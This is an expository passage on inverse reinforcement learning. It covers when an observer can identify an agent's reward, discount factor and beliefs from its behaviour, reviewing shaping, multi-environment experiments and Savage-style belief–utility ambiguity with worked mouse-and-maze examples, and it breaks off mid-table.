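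The experimenter must be able to build any dynamics because the contests and gambles require doors that join any room to any other and send the mouse through with exact probabilities. Amin and Singh call such complete control of an agent's environment unrealistic, and they go on to study an experimenter who can only put up walls in a grid.

### If rewards belong to moves

Amin and Singh assume that reward depends only on the state. A perfectly rational agent's rewards could also depend on the move from one state to the next, and the observer would then identify them less completely.

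Return to rooms A and B, with a discount factor of 0.9, and give the two rewards from that example to two mice. The settler gets 1 for each step it spends in B. The arriver has the shaped version, with 9 for moving into B, nothing for staying there, and $-9$ for moving out. Here is what several lives are worth to each of them:

| Life | Settler | Arriver |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in A, moves to B, stays there | 9 | 9 |
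| Starts in A, moves to B, slides back after one step, stays in A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Starts in A, takes a trapdoor that leads to B half the time, stays where it lands | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Starts in B, stays there | 10 | 0 |
| Starts in B, leaves at once, stays in A | 1 | −9 |

Every life that starts in A is worth the same to both mice, and every life that starts in B is worth 10 less to the arriver. The difference doesn't depend on what the mouse does in either case, so the two mice always make the same choices. The sliding floor in the second row doesn't favour the arriver, even though the arriver gains 9 on the way in. It loses 9 one step later, and $9 - 0.9 \times 9 = 0.9$, which is what a single step in B is worth to the settler.

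The same holds in every maze. New dynamics change how likely each path is, but not the total of $-\Phi(s_0)$ that shaping adds along it:

$$V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ and all dynamics.}$$

Skalse and Abate prove this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An observer who watched both mice in every possible maze still could not tell which was which.

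*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares shaping to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to travel between two points doesn't depend on the route. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved a converse in 1999, that any added term that isn't shaping changes the best policies for some reward function under some dynamics. Their proof had to allow jumps between any two states. Jenner and colleagues show that the converse still holds if some moves are known to be impossible, as in a grid where only the positions of the walls are in doubt. Their condition is that whenever two different next states are possible from a state, separate actions can lead to them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) treats two rewards as equivalent, for a fixed discount factor, if they differ only by shaping and multiplication by a positive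 number.

This larger family disappears under Amin and Singh's premise. By Kang's condition, if rewards depend only on the room and any room can follow any other, the only shaping left is an added constant. Wulfe and colleagues make the same point in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022). So shaping disappears because of an assumption about the agent, not because the observer can run many experiments.

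*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), the paper with the crippled ant, seems to disagree, because it argues that a shaped reward can fail when the dynamics change. In its example, the shaping has become part of the reward for an action, as it did for the observer who recorded "9 for pulling the right lever", and such a reward does fail. But the paper also states a theorem that a reward which gives the right behaviour under all dynamics must depend on the state alone. Taken literally, this is false for rewards assigned to moves. The arriver's reward depends on the next room, and it leads to the same best policies as the settler's under all dynamics.

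An observer can distinguish some rewards for moves from rewards for rooms. Suppose a third mouse gets 9 for entering B and loses nothing by leaving. It will pace back and forth as long as the doors are open. In Amin and Singh's contest between A and B, it leaves both rooms, so the observer must conclude that it values them equally. Other mazes would reveal the mistake, because this mouse will give up far more to be free to pace than to stay permanently in either room. Behaviour can therefore show that no reward for rooms alone fits, but if one does fit, the observer can't tell whether it is the true reward or a shaped version of it.

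How serious this is depends on what the observer hoped to recover. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent chooses among lotteries over whole histories, its choices determine the reward up to a positive multiplier, the rewards of moves that can never occur, and shaping that gives every starting state the same potential. These changes apply a positive affine transformation to the utility of a whole history, and the constant comes from the shaping. If the mouse never chooses where it starts, each starting room can have its own constant. Even then, the observer learns how the mouse ranks the histories open to it, but not how the utility of a history divides among its steps.

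The division doesn't matter for predicting the mouse's behaviour or for building a robot that acts on its behalf. It does matter to an experimenter who wants to be kind to the mouse and has to choose where it starts, if she measures its welfare by its rewards. The settler does better starting in B, where it gets 10 rather than the 9 it would get from A. The arriver does better starting in A, where it gets 9, than in B, where it gets 0 because it never earns the reward for arriving.

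One change to the environment would tell the two apart. Suppose the experimenter could change the mouse's discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma'$ while its rewards stayed as they were. The shaping terms would no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma')^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma - \gamma')\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma')^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1}).$$

The last sum depends on where the mouse goes. With $\gamma' = 0.5$, moving from A to B and staying there is worth 1 to the settler and still 9 to the arriver. If both could instead have an immediate treat worth 3 and then stay in A, the settler would take the treat and the arriver would go to B. Amin and Singh's definition of equivalence covers all discount factors, but their procedure never requires varying them, and an observer can't make a mouse less patient by rearranging walls and trapdoors.

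## Which environments are enough when the choice is limited?

An experimenter who can send a mouse from any room to any other, with any probability, needs about 30 mazes to infer its utility function over a thousand rooms. Most observers have much less control. A robotics laboratory can easily change the weight of a block or the friction of a table, but it can't change the laws of motion. What such an observer can learn depends on how the available environments differ and on whether the agent makes informative mistakes.

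### Two mazes for a mouse that makes mistakes

A Boltzmann-rational mouse's choice frequencies give the observer equations, not just inequalities, so two mazes can be enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for the variant in which the agent earns a bonus for spreading out its choices. They assume that the reward depends on the state and the action, and that the observer knows $\beta$.

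In a single maze, potential shaping lets the observer add $f(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) f(s')$ to the reward, for any function $f$ of the room, without changing the mouse's behaviour. Another maze, with dynamics $\tilde P$ and discount factor $\tilde\gamma$, leaves a family of the same form but with different numbers in it. The reward has to fit both mazes, so a term stays ambiguous only if it belongs to both families:

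$$f(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, f(s') = g(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, g(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Constant functions always solve these equations. If there are no other solutions, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant. With $d$ rooms and $k$ actions, there are $kd$ equations for $2d$ unknowns, so the observer has a good chance of doing this if the actions have varied effects.

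The two levers from earlier make a small example. At first only the right one takes the mouse from A to B for good, and then the experimenter swaps them. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ in both mazes, and let $f$ and $g$ be 0 at A. If $f$ is $x$ at B and $g$ is $y$ at B, the two mazes allow these changes to the reward:

| Action | Original levers | Swapped levers |
|---|---|---|
| Left lever in A | $0$ | $-0.9y$ |
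| Right lever in A | $-0.9x$ | $0$ |
| Either lever in B | $0.1x$ | $0.1y$ |

An added constant makes no difference, so the two columns only have to differ by the same amount in every row. The differences are $0.9y$, $-0.9x$ and $0.1x - 0.1y$. The top two rows agree only if $x = -y$. The last difference is then $-0.2y$, which equals $0.9y$ only if $y = 0$, so $x$ must be zero too. Only a constant remains ambiguous, whereas either maze alone would have allowed any value of $x$ or $y$.

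Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. The observer stacks one block of rows for each action and counts how many rows are independent (the *rank* of the matrix). She can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{a_1} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde P_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{a_k} & I-\tilde\gamma \tilde P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2d-1.$$

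For the levers, the matrix has four rows. The two rows for room B are identical, and the other two are independent of them and of each other, so the rank is 3, as required for two rooms. Rolland and colleagues also generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them passed, but random dynamics lack the structure that makes a pair of environments fail.

The assumption about actions matters as much as it did for a perfect planner. The arriver, the mouse that gets 9 for moving into B whichever lever took it there, has no fixed reward for pulling the left lever. It behaves exactly like the settler in both mazes, so the observer will conclude that it gets 1 for every step in B.

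### Differences that don't help

The observer could also watch two mice in the same maze that have the same reward but different patience. Rolland and colleagues prove that this is enough to infer the reward exactly when watching one mouse in that maze would be enough to infer a reward that depends only on the room. So it works in the maze with a door between every pair of rooms, but not in the one where the mouse must alternate between floors, because a bonus for being upstairs doesn't change the mouse's choices there at any level of patience.

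The floor in that maze is an example of an *exogenous variable*, one whose next value depends only on its present value. Other examples are the weather and, for a small investor, the stock market. Suppose a timer turns a lamp on and off over the whole maze, and the mouse enjoys the light. Its choices never affect how much light it gets, so we can't infer from them that it enjoys the light. Rolland and colleagues prove that if every environment contains such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward, even if the timer runs differently in each.

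Two mazes that pass the test can still be of little use if they are nearly the same, because the equations are then nearly redundant and small errors in the measured choice frequencies become large errors in the reward. Cao and colleagues point out that an observer with real data needs the mazes to pass by a comfortable margin. If she has only estimated the dynamics, she needs a margin to be sure that the true dynamics pass, and Rolland and colleagues calculate how large it must be.

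A deadline can replace the extra maze. The mouse's behaviour changes as a known end time approaches, and Cao and colleagues show that these changes can identify a reward that stays the same throughout, provided the observer knows what the final state is worth. In the four-room maze, two moves are enough if the mouse may also stay where it is. On the last move it has nothing left to plan for, so its choices reveal how the rewards for the actions within a room compare. On the move before, its choice of where to go reveals how the rooms compare. The upstairs–downstairs maze still fails, because a deadline gives the mouse no more control over which floor it is on.

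### Choosing from the mazes at hand

An observer can use these results to check whether a given set of mazes is enough, but not to choose which maze to try next. Amin and Singh study that choice for an experimenter who has a fixed list of possible environments and observes a perfect planner. With each experiment, she wants to shrink the volume of the set of rewards that still fit the planner's behaviour. For each environment on the list, she works out how much volume the least helpful behaviour would remove, and she picks the environment where that amount is largest.

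This greedy rule looks only one step ahead, but it can't do very badly, because an experiment never removes more volume later than it would have earlier. If the best strategy can guarantee to remove a certain volume with $n$ mazes, the greedy rule removes at least that volume minus $\epsilon$ with $n \ln(V/\epsilon)$ mazes, where $V$ is the starting volume. For example, if $n = 10$ and $\epsilon$ is one per cent of $V$, the greedy rule needs 47 mazes. The best strategy may still remove little volume if the list contains no informative mazes. A solid with a small volume can also be long and thin, which would leave the reward of some room very uncertain.

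Amin and Singh's simulations therefore measure the error in the reward directly. The experimenter can put up walls in a 10×10 grid. One square is worth 10 to the agent, five are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. The score is the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 runs. Amin and Singh tried the standard single-environment method on 100 random mazes with a range of settings, and even the best combination of maze and settings had an error above 5. With 25 random mazes, the error fell to 0.97. The greedy rule reached the same error with 16 mazes and cut it to 0.27 with 25. An error of 0.97 is almost the entire value of a square worth 1, so 25 random mazes were not enough to separate those squares from the ones worth nothing.

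The experimenter saw the agent's full policy in every maze, but the observer in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) sees only sample runs. She repeatedly picks an environment from a fixed set and watches one or more runs by a Boltzmann agent. The reward must be a weighted sum of features she knows, and she must also know how reliably the agent chooses better actions.

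Their measure of information is how strongly the agent's best policy would respond to a small change in the reward. In a given environment, the policy doesn't respond at all to shaping or to changes in rooms that the agent can't reach, so no number of runs in that environment would reveal them. The best environment to pick is one that is informative about whatever the earlier runs left uncertain. Working this out requires a rough idea of the reward, so the observer first goes through all the environments in turn.

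Villin and colleagues measure success by what an agent would lose if it planned with the inferred reward instead of the true one, in whichever available environment makes this loss largest. After the warm-up, with $n$ choices of environment and $m$ runs after each, they prove that the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal between them, and $d_\star$ is a similar number that also allows for noise in the runs. Twice as many choices halve the bound. The number of available environments affects only the length of the warm-up. An observer who kept going through all of them in turn would have a bound that grows with their number, since she would keep returning to environments with nothing left to teach her.

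For an environment outside the available set, there is a further term that doesn't shrink with more data. Its size depends on how much behaviour in that environment responds to parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. Only adding different environments to the set can reduce it.

In one experiment the observer had ten training environments and 100 runs, and Villin and colleagues then tested the inferred reward in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100:

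| Method | Training set evenly varied | Training set unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by information, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Choosing by information, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Every environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferring a reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments are evenly varied, having several matters more than choosing well among them, but when some are redundant and others unusual, the choice matters a lot. In both columns, inferring a reward from one environment did worse than copying what the agent did there, even though people usually infer a reward because it should carry over to new environments.

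The largest saving came in a set of 100 random mazes. An observer who chose mazes by information and skipped the warm-up did as well in 20 runs as one who went through the mazes in turn did in 100. The guarantee requires a warm-up, so it doesn't cover this fivefold saving. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, the method caught up after about 60 runs. The observer often picked mazes that the agent couldn't solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the agent wanders at random, which shows that it finds all the squares it can reach equally good.

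A teacher who already knows the reward also has to choose environments when conveying it to a machine. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* describes a method that first picks environments whose constraints on the reward complement each other, then picks what to show or tell the machine in each. In new environments, machines taught this way lost less reward than machines whose teacher spread the same budget evenly. In one small grid world, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two paths narrowed it down more than demonstrations did, because a teacher can compare paths that no good agent would take. Even unlimited feedback in one environment, however, leaves part of the reward undetermined.

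### When somebody else chooses the tasks

A household robot can't choose its tasks based on what they would teach it. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and colleagues let the tasks arrive in any order, even an adversarial one. For each task, the robot proposes a policy. If the policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best by the person's standards, nothing happens. Otherwise, as when the robot parks the car well but blocks in the neighbours, the policy counts as a mistake and the person shows the robot what she would have done.

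The robot keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains every reward function it still considers possible, and it acts on the reward at the centre. A mistake proves that the true reward lies on one side of a plane through the centre. The robot discards the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left. With $d$ unknown rewards between $-1$ and 1, this reduces the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. The volume can't shrink forever, because rewards very close to the true one never cause a mistake and so always remain. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

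$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}.$$

The four-room maze has three unknown rewards once we fix one room's reward at zero. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the robot makes at most 101 mistakes, whether it faces a thousand tasks or a billion. However, this bound doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, and the last one could come after years of good performance. Amin and colleagues also prove that on the worst sequence of tasks, the number of mistakes any method makes grows at least as fast as $d \log(1/\epsilon)$.

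A robot can stop making mistakes without having learned the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the demonstration it sees after its first mistake and make no more, yet know no more about the reward than someone who has watched behaviour in a single maze. Amin and colleagues show that the robot knows the reward to within $\epsilon$ if no possible task could make it err again, but a run of successes on tasks picked by someone else can't establish that no such task exists.

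### When the discount factor is unknown

An experimenter who can only put up walls must know how patient the agent is to use any of these methods, because they compare journeys of different lengths. The contests and gambles available to an experimenter who can build any maze don't require this knowledge. When the agent on the grid chose y at four steps over x at eleven, the lower limit on y's worth relative to x was 48% with $\gamma = 0.9$, but it would be only 21% with $\gamma = 0.8$.

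Economists usually assume a value for the discount factor because choices alone can't separate it from rewards. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) credits this result to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In a single environment, the observer can pick any discount factor and find a reward that fits the choices perfectly.

She can do better if she knows that two situations differ only in their consequences. If pulling a lever takes the same effort in two rooms but leads to different futures, any difference in how often the mouse pulls it must come from how much the mouse cares about those futures. Economists call this assumption an *exclusion restriction*. Abbring and Daljord (2018) prove in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that one such restriction narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values,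 which may contain more than one. Many economists had assumed that it would leave only one.

Suppose the lever in one room brings a treat worth 5 after one step and a shock worth $-6$ after two, and the lever in the other room brings nothing. The experimenter already knows these values. From the choice frequencies she finds that the mouse values the lever with consequences 1 more than the other, so

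$$5\gamma - 6\gamma^2 = 1.$$

Both $\gamma = 1/2$ and $\gamma = 1/3$ solve this equation. The more patient mouse cares more about both the treat and the shock. Kang proves that the economists' model and the Boltzmann-type agent give the same choice probabilities, so the same difficulty arises in machine learning.

Some agents give extra weight to the present moment on top of ordinary discounting, and so have two unknown discount factors. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the observer then needs at least two exclusion restrictions. She has to justify each one from outside knowledge, for example that the lever is equally stiff in both rooms. Abbring and Daljord show that these restrictions rule out some patterns of choice, so the data can sometimes prove a restriction wrong.

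### Enough to predict, too little to know

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour does not need to know the full reward. Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in two observed environments also gives the right behaviour in a third. This requires that watching the agent in the third environment would add nothing to what the observer knows about the reward. They state this requirement as another condition on ranks, which the observer can check before the agent enters the new environment.

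One test used a grid where a changing wind pushes the agent about. Because the wind is an exogenous variable, no number of environments can identify the reward. But after watching agents under four wind patterns, the observer could predict behaviour under patterns she had never seen, and watching a fifth agent would have given her no more information. Similarly, in a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks, watching the firm at two low levels of volatility was enough to predict its choices at a level fifteen times the higher of the two.

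In the firm's case the observer could also recover the reward exactly, but only by assuming that it was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment. That assumption rules out the possibility that the firm simply likes good times, which its behaviour could not have ruled out. Similarly, an observer may predict every move of the mouse under the timed lamp, in every maze with a timer, and still not know whether it likes the light. If somebody then installs a switch that the mouse can reach, the observer can't predict whether the mouse will use it, and a robot that has learned the mouse's reward from her won't know whether to leave the lamp on.

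## Can behaviour separate what an agent wants from what it believes?

Up to now the mouse has known the rules of every maze it enters, so its choices have depended only on its goal, its patience and its mistakes. If an agent is unsure or wrong about the world, its choices also depend on its beliefs, and the observer has to infer both the beliefs and the goal from the same choices.

### A bet on rain

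An ice-cream seller can choose one of two tickets. One pays €100 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays €100 if it stays dry. She is indifferent between them. She may think rain and dry weather are equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or she may give rain a probability of only 0.25 and value money three times as much on a wet day, when she sells nothing. The rain ticket is then worth $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75$ and the dry ticket $0.75 \times 1 = 0.75$, so she would be indifferent in this case too.

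Offering her more tickets wouldn't distinguish the two accounts. A ticket that pays $x$ in rain and $y$ in dry weather is worth $\tfrac12 u(x) + \tfrac12 u(y)$ on the first account and $\tfrac34 u(x) + \tfrac34 u(y)$ on the second, where $u$ is the utility of money on a dry day. The second figure is always one and a half times the first, so the two accounts rank all tickets in the same order. Her bets reveal only the product of probability and utility in each kind of weather.

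Utility that varies with circumstances in this way is called *state-dependent*, and it is common. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) gives the example of health insurance, where the value of money depends on whether the buyer is ill.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided the problem by stating the probabilities in their lotteries. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that seems to do without stated probabilities. In his setting, a *state* settles everything the agent is unsure about, and an *act* gives an outcome in every state, as a ticket does. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, sets out the theorem for finitely many states $s_1, \dots, s_n$, although Savage's own version needs infinitely many. If an agent's preferences over all possible acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there are a probability $p$ and a utility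 function $u$ such that the agent finds act $f$ at least as good as act $g$ exactly when

$$\sum_i p(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)) \;\geq\; \sum_i p(s_i)\,u(g(s_i)).$$

Only one $p$ makes this work, and $u$ is unique up to a positive affine transformation. For the ice-cream seller, the theorem gives rain a probability of exactly one half.

It can do so only because the formula uses the same $u$ in every state. If we let utility depend on the state, we can replace $p$ by any other probability $q$ that gives every state some chance, and make up for it with the utilities

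$$v_i(x) = \frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,u(x).$$

In each state, $q$ times $v_i$ equals $p$ times $u$, so the agent's choices stay the same. For the seller, lowering the probability of rain from 1/2 to 1/4 multiplies utility by 2 in rain and by 2/3 in dry weather. The first factor is three times the second, which is the ratio we started with. Baccelli points out that we could attribute the same beliefs to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms and explain all the differences in their behaviour by differences in taste.

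Savage included axioms meant to keep utility independent of the state. They require the agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state, which rules out someone who prefers an umbrella in the rain but sunglasses in the sun. The seller satisfies these axioms because she prefers €100 to €50 in any weather. But we can't tell from her ranking of tickets whether the extra €50 matters more to her on a wet day than on a dry one, and according to Baccelli, stricter axioms of this kind could not fix that.

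Jacques Drèze had noticed the problem by 1961, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane emphasized it in 1990. Edi Karni concludes in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that we can't test whether Savage's probabilities are a person's actual beliefs, even if a probability measure does describe her beliefs and her choices fit the theory perfectly. Choices don't even reveal which events a person thinks are impossible. If the seller ignores every ticket that pays out in snow, she may think it can't snow, or she may have no use for money when it does.

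The observer can learn more about what the seller wants than about what she believes. Replacing $p$ by $q$ multiplies utility in each state by a positive number, so within each state it preserves the ranking of outcomes and the ranking of the gaps between them. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify desires, while leaving beliefs essentially open. This seems right if the aim is to predict the seller's bets, but it seems to overstate what choices identify if the aim is to help her. Suppose a friend knows that the chance of rain is really 50% and can choose a ticket for her. On the first account the tickets are equally good, and on the second the rain ticket is worth three times as much. To choose between them, the friend has to compare the seller's utility on wet days with her utility on dry days, and her bets don't reveal that comparison.

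Beliefs and tastes can also offset each other when both depend on the act. A manager may think that her effort makes high profits more likely, but also dislike effort. Baccelli shows that the two effects can cancel out, so that her choices look exactly like those of someone who thinks effort has no effect on profits and doesn't mind making it.

### Choices that would tell them apart

To separate the two accounts, the observer needs choices in which the seller's own estimate of the weather plays no part. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, first accept that many probabilities fit her preferences, and then give an economic argument for singling one out. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) asks instead for a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome. The seller might compare these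 two:

- an even chance of "rain and €100" or "dry and nothing"
- an even chance of "dry and €100" or "rain and nothing"

It rains half the time in both lotteries, so her feelings about the weather itself don't affect her choice. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she is indifferent, and if it is worth more in the rain, she prefers the first lottery. The observer can work out her utilities from choices like this and then use her ordinary bets to find her probabilities. The probabilities are unique, except that no choice can reveal the probability of a state in which every prize is equally good to her.

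Nobody can offer her such a lottery, because nobody can make it rain with probability one half. She can only say which she would choose, and the observer has to trust her answer.

An experimenter with a maze has more power than a bookmaker. The lotteries that Amin and Singh use to measure rewards work only if the mouse knows the odds.

### An agent that has to find out where it is

Suppose the mouse is not told the odds and has never seen this kind of gamble. It expects any gamble to lead to the worst room half the time. The water room is worth 0.3 to it, on the scale where the worst room is 0 and the best is 1. The experimenter runs her search as before, changing the true odds from maze to maze. But every maze looks the same to the mouse when it first has to choose, so it always takes the gamble, which it thinks is worth 0.5. Each time, the experimenter infers that the water room is worth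 less than the gamble's true value. After ten mazes, she concludes that the water room is worth less than 1/1,024. The mouse can't learn the true odds, because every gamble ends in a room it can't leave.

Observing an agent in all possible environments reveals less if the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. An agent that knows its environment can have a different policy for each one, but an agent that doesn't has a single policy for all of them and must act the same way in any two that have looked the same so far. All the experiments together reveal only this complete policy, which depends on the agent's *prior beliefs*, the probabilities it gave to each environment before it saw anything. Cohen's *IRL in General Environments* argues that a machine must handle such settings if it is to learn human goals.

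Learning might seem to solve the problem, because experience should correct the agent's beliefs. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and the seller notices. If money is worth three times as much to her on every wet day, she will come to prefer the rain ticket. If it is worth the same to her whatever the weather, she will stay indifferent. Her bets over several years would then distinguish the two accounts.

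They do so only if we assume that the factor of three never changes. A utility function over whole histories needn't obey any such rule, and with that freedom the ambiguity returns in full. Let $p(h)$ be the probability the agent gives to the observations in a history $h$, given the actions in it, and let $q(h)$ be the probability under any other beliefs that don't rule out a possible history. Define a new utility function

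$$u'(h) = \frac{p(h)}{q(h)}\,u(h).$$

An agent with beliefs $q$ and utility $u'$ gives every plan the same expected utility as the original agent. Partway through a plan, the two agents still rank the remaining options the same way, because the observations already made only multiply every option's expected utility by the same positive factor. So over any finite number of steps, a complete policy that fits one set of beliefs fits all the others too. The alternative agent may even never learn, because preferences that change with what it has observed can affect its behaviour in the same way as learning.

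But such tastes soon become very strange. If $p$ gives rain a probability of one half each day and $q$ gives it a quarter, ten wet days in a row multiply the utility of a history by 1,024, and a hundred multiply it by about $10^{30}$. An observer willing to rule out tastes like that can learn something about the agent's beliefs.

In practice, researchers also restrict what the agent can believe. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that an agent knows the basic structure of its task but may be wrong about the numbers in it. The observer then has to infer only a few numbers to describe the agent's beliefs. The paper tests the method on a simulated agent that steers towards fireflies in virtual reality, a task borrowed from neuroscience.

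### From a known goal to the agent's beliefs

An observer who already knows an agent's goal can use the agent's behaviour to find out what it knows about the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can recover the dynamics of the environment from the policy of any agent that can carry out enough long instructions. The environment must have finitely many states, rules that don't change, and a route from every state to every other.

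We can see how by replacing the mouse with a robot that follows instructions. An instruction is a series of subgoals, such as "go to the nest, then to the water", or a choice between several such series. The robot must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible robot on instructions with up to $n$ subgoals in a row.

Now suppose a trapdoor leads to the cheese room with probability 0.3, and an experimenter wants to extract this number from the robot. She gives it a choice between two tasks:

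- press the left lever, then go through the trapdoor 20 times and land in the cheese room at most $k$ times
- press the right lever, then go through the trapdoor 20 times and land in the cheese room more than $k$ times

The first lever the robot presses shows which task it is more likely to complete. The chance of at most five landings is about 42%, and of at most six about 61%. A perfect robot therefore presses the right lever for every $k$ up to five and the left lever from six onwards. The experimenter gets her estimate of 0.3 from the switch at six out of 20.

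In general, if $P$ is the true probability and $\hat P$ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$\big|\hat P - P\big| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 if the robot can handle 101 subgoals in a row, and about 0.02 if it can handle 1,001. For very rare events, the bound is large relative to their probability, so a robot can be competent without knowing much about them.

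Long instructions are essential for inferring the transition probabilities from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues also study an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach at the next step, and they prove that its policy provides no information about those probabilities. They note that theorems like Savage's typically concern such one-off choices.

The method was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some instructions, so the guarantee did not apply to them. The method's average error still shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the longest series of subgoals that an agent could handle with an average shortfall of 4%.

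This result complements IRL, as Richens and colleagues point out:

| Method | What the observer starts with | What she works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Dynamics and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Dynamics and policy | Goal |
| Richens and colleagues' method | Goal and policy | Dynamics |

IRL needs the agent's policy in several environments to infer its goal, and the reverse method needs the agent's policy for several goals to infer the dynamics. Neither helps an observer who has only a policy, because each method requires knowing what the other infers.

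The theorem recovers the real dynamics because it measures success in the real world. To recover beliefs instead, Richens and colleagues assume that the robot does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same procedure then returns that model, including its mistakes. For example, if the robot wrongly believes that the trapdoor leads to cheese half the time, it switches levers at about ten landings. This assumption is weaker than Savage's axioms because it allows the robot to plan imperfectly.

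Knowing the goal plays the same role here as Savage's assumption that utility doesn't depend on the state. The experimenter assumes that success with many cheese landings is worth no more to the robot than success with few. If the robot instead values the second task three times as much as the first, it presses the right lever until the chance of at most $k$ landings passes 75%, which happens at $k = 7$. She then estimates the probability at 0.35 instead of 0.3.

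With 2,000 trips through the trapdoor instead of 20, the same bias would move her estimate by less than 0.01. On these tasks, the robot still succeeds at least a third as often as the best possible robot, so the theorem covers it with $\delta = 2/3$. A fixed bias towards some outcomes therefore can't hide an agent's beliefs for long. Hiding them requires preferences that grow more extreme with every observation, like those that multiplied utility by $10^{30}$ after a hundred wet days.

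Richens and colleagues assume that the robot never acts at random and can see exactly where it is. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. The robot must now have $\delta < 1/2$, because one that chose its first lever by tossing a coin would do at least half as well as the best robot while revealing nothing. With $n$ uses of the trapdoor, the error is at most

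$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)\,L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 100 uses, this comes to about 0.07.

The result holds even if every room looks the same to the robot. After pressing the first lever, it can wander at random and still complete its task as often as any robot could, since there is no deadline. It may succeed without ever noticing. It only has to know which task is more likely to succeed, which depends on the trapdoor's true odds. Cifuentes admits that this is strange and attributes it to the instructions referring to the real rooms. If they referred only to what the robot can see, it could follow them perfectly without knowing the hidden dynamics. The result might also fail if the robot had to hurry. Real agents usually have limited time and goals that refer only to what they can see, so the extension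 is weaker than its title suggests.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler instructions are enough for a robot that never acts at random. The experimenter can offer it a choice between landing in the cheese room several times in a row and missing it several times in a row. A perfect robot that knows the trapdoor's odds would rather attempt 33 misses than ten landings, but would rather attempt ten landings than 34 misses. These choices narrow the probability of landing in the cheese room to a small range around 0.3, and the error falls roughly as $\log n / n$, faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

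### Beliefs about circumstances the agent has never met

An agent can know everything about the environment it learned in and still hold beliefs that matter only in other environments. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can infer about these beliefs. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it believes has the highest expected utility, and that the observer can see this utility in the data. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning it is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it.

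Their example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. Patients have blood pressure at level 0 or level 1, and they come in five equally common types that neither the AI nor the observer can see. The AI knows how often each treatment works at each level. Now the hospital wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everybody's blood pressure to level 1. Here are two sets of beliefs that the AI might hold about which patients recover:

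| Type | Usual level | Usual result, treatment 0 / 1 | With second drug, beliefs A | With second drug, beliefs B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
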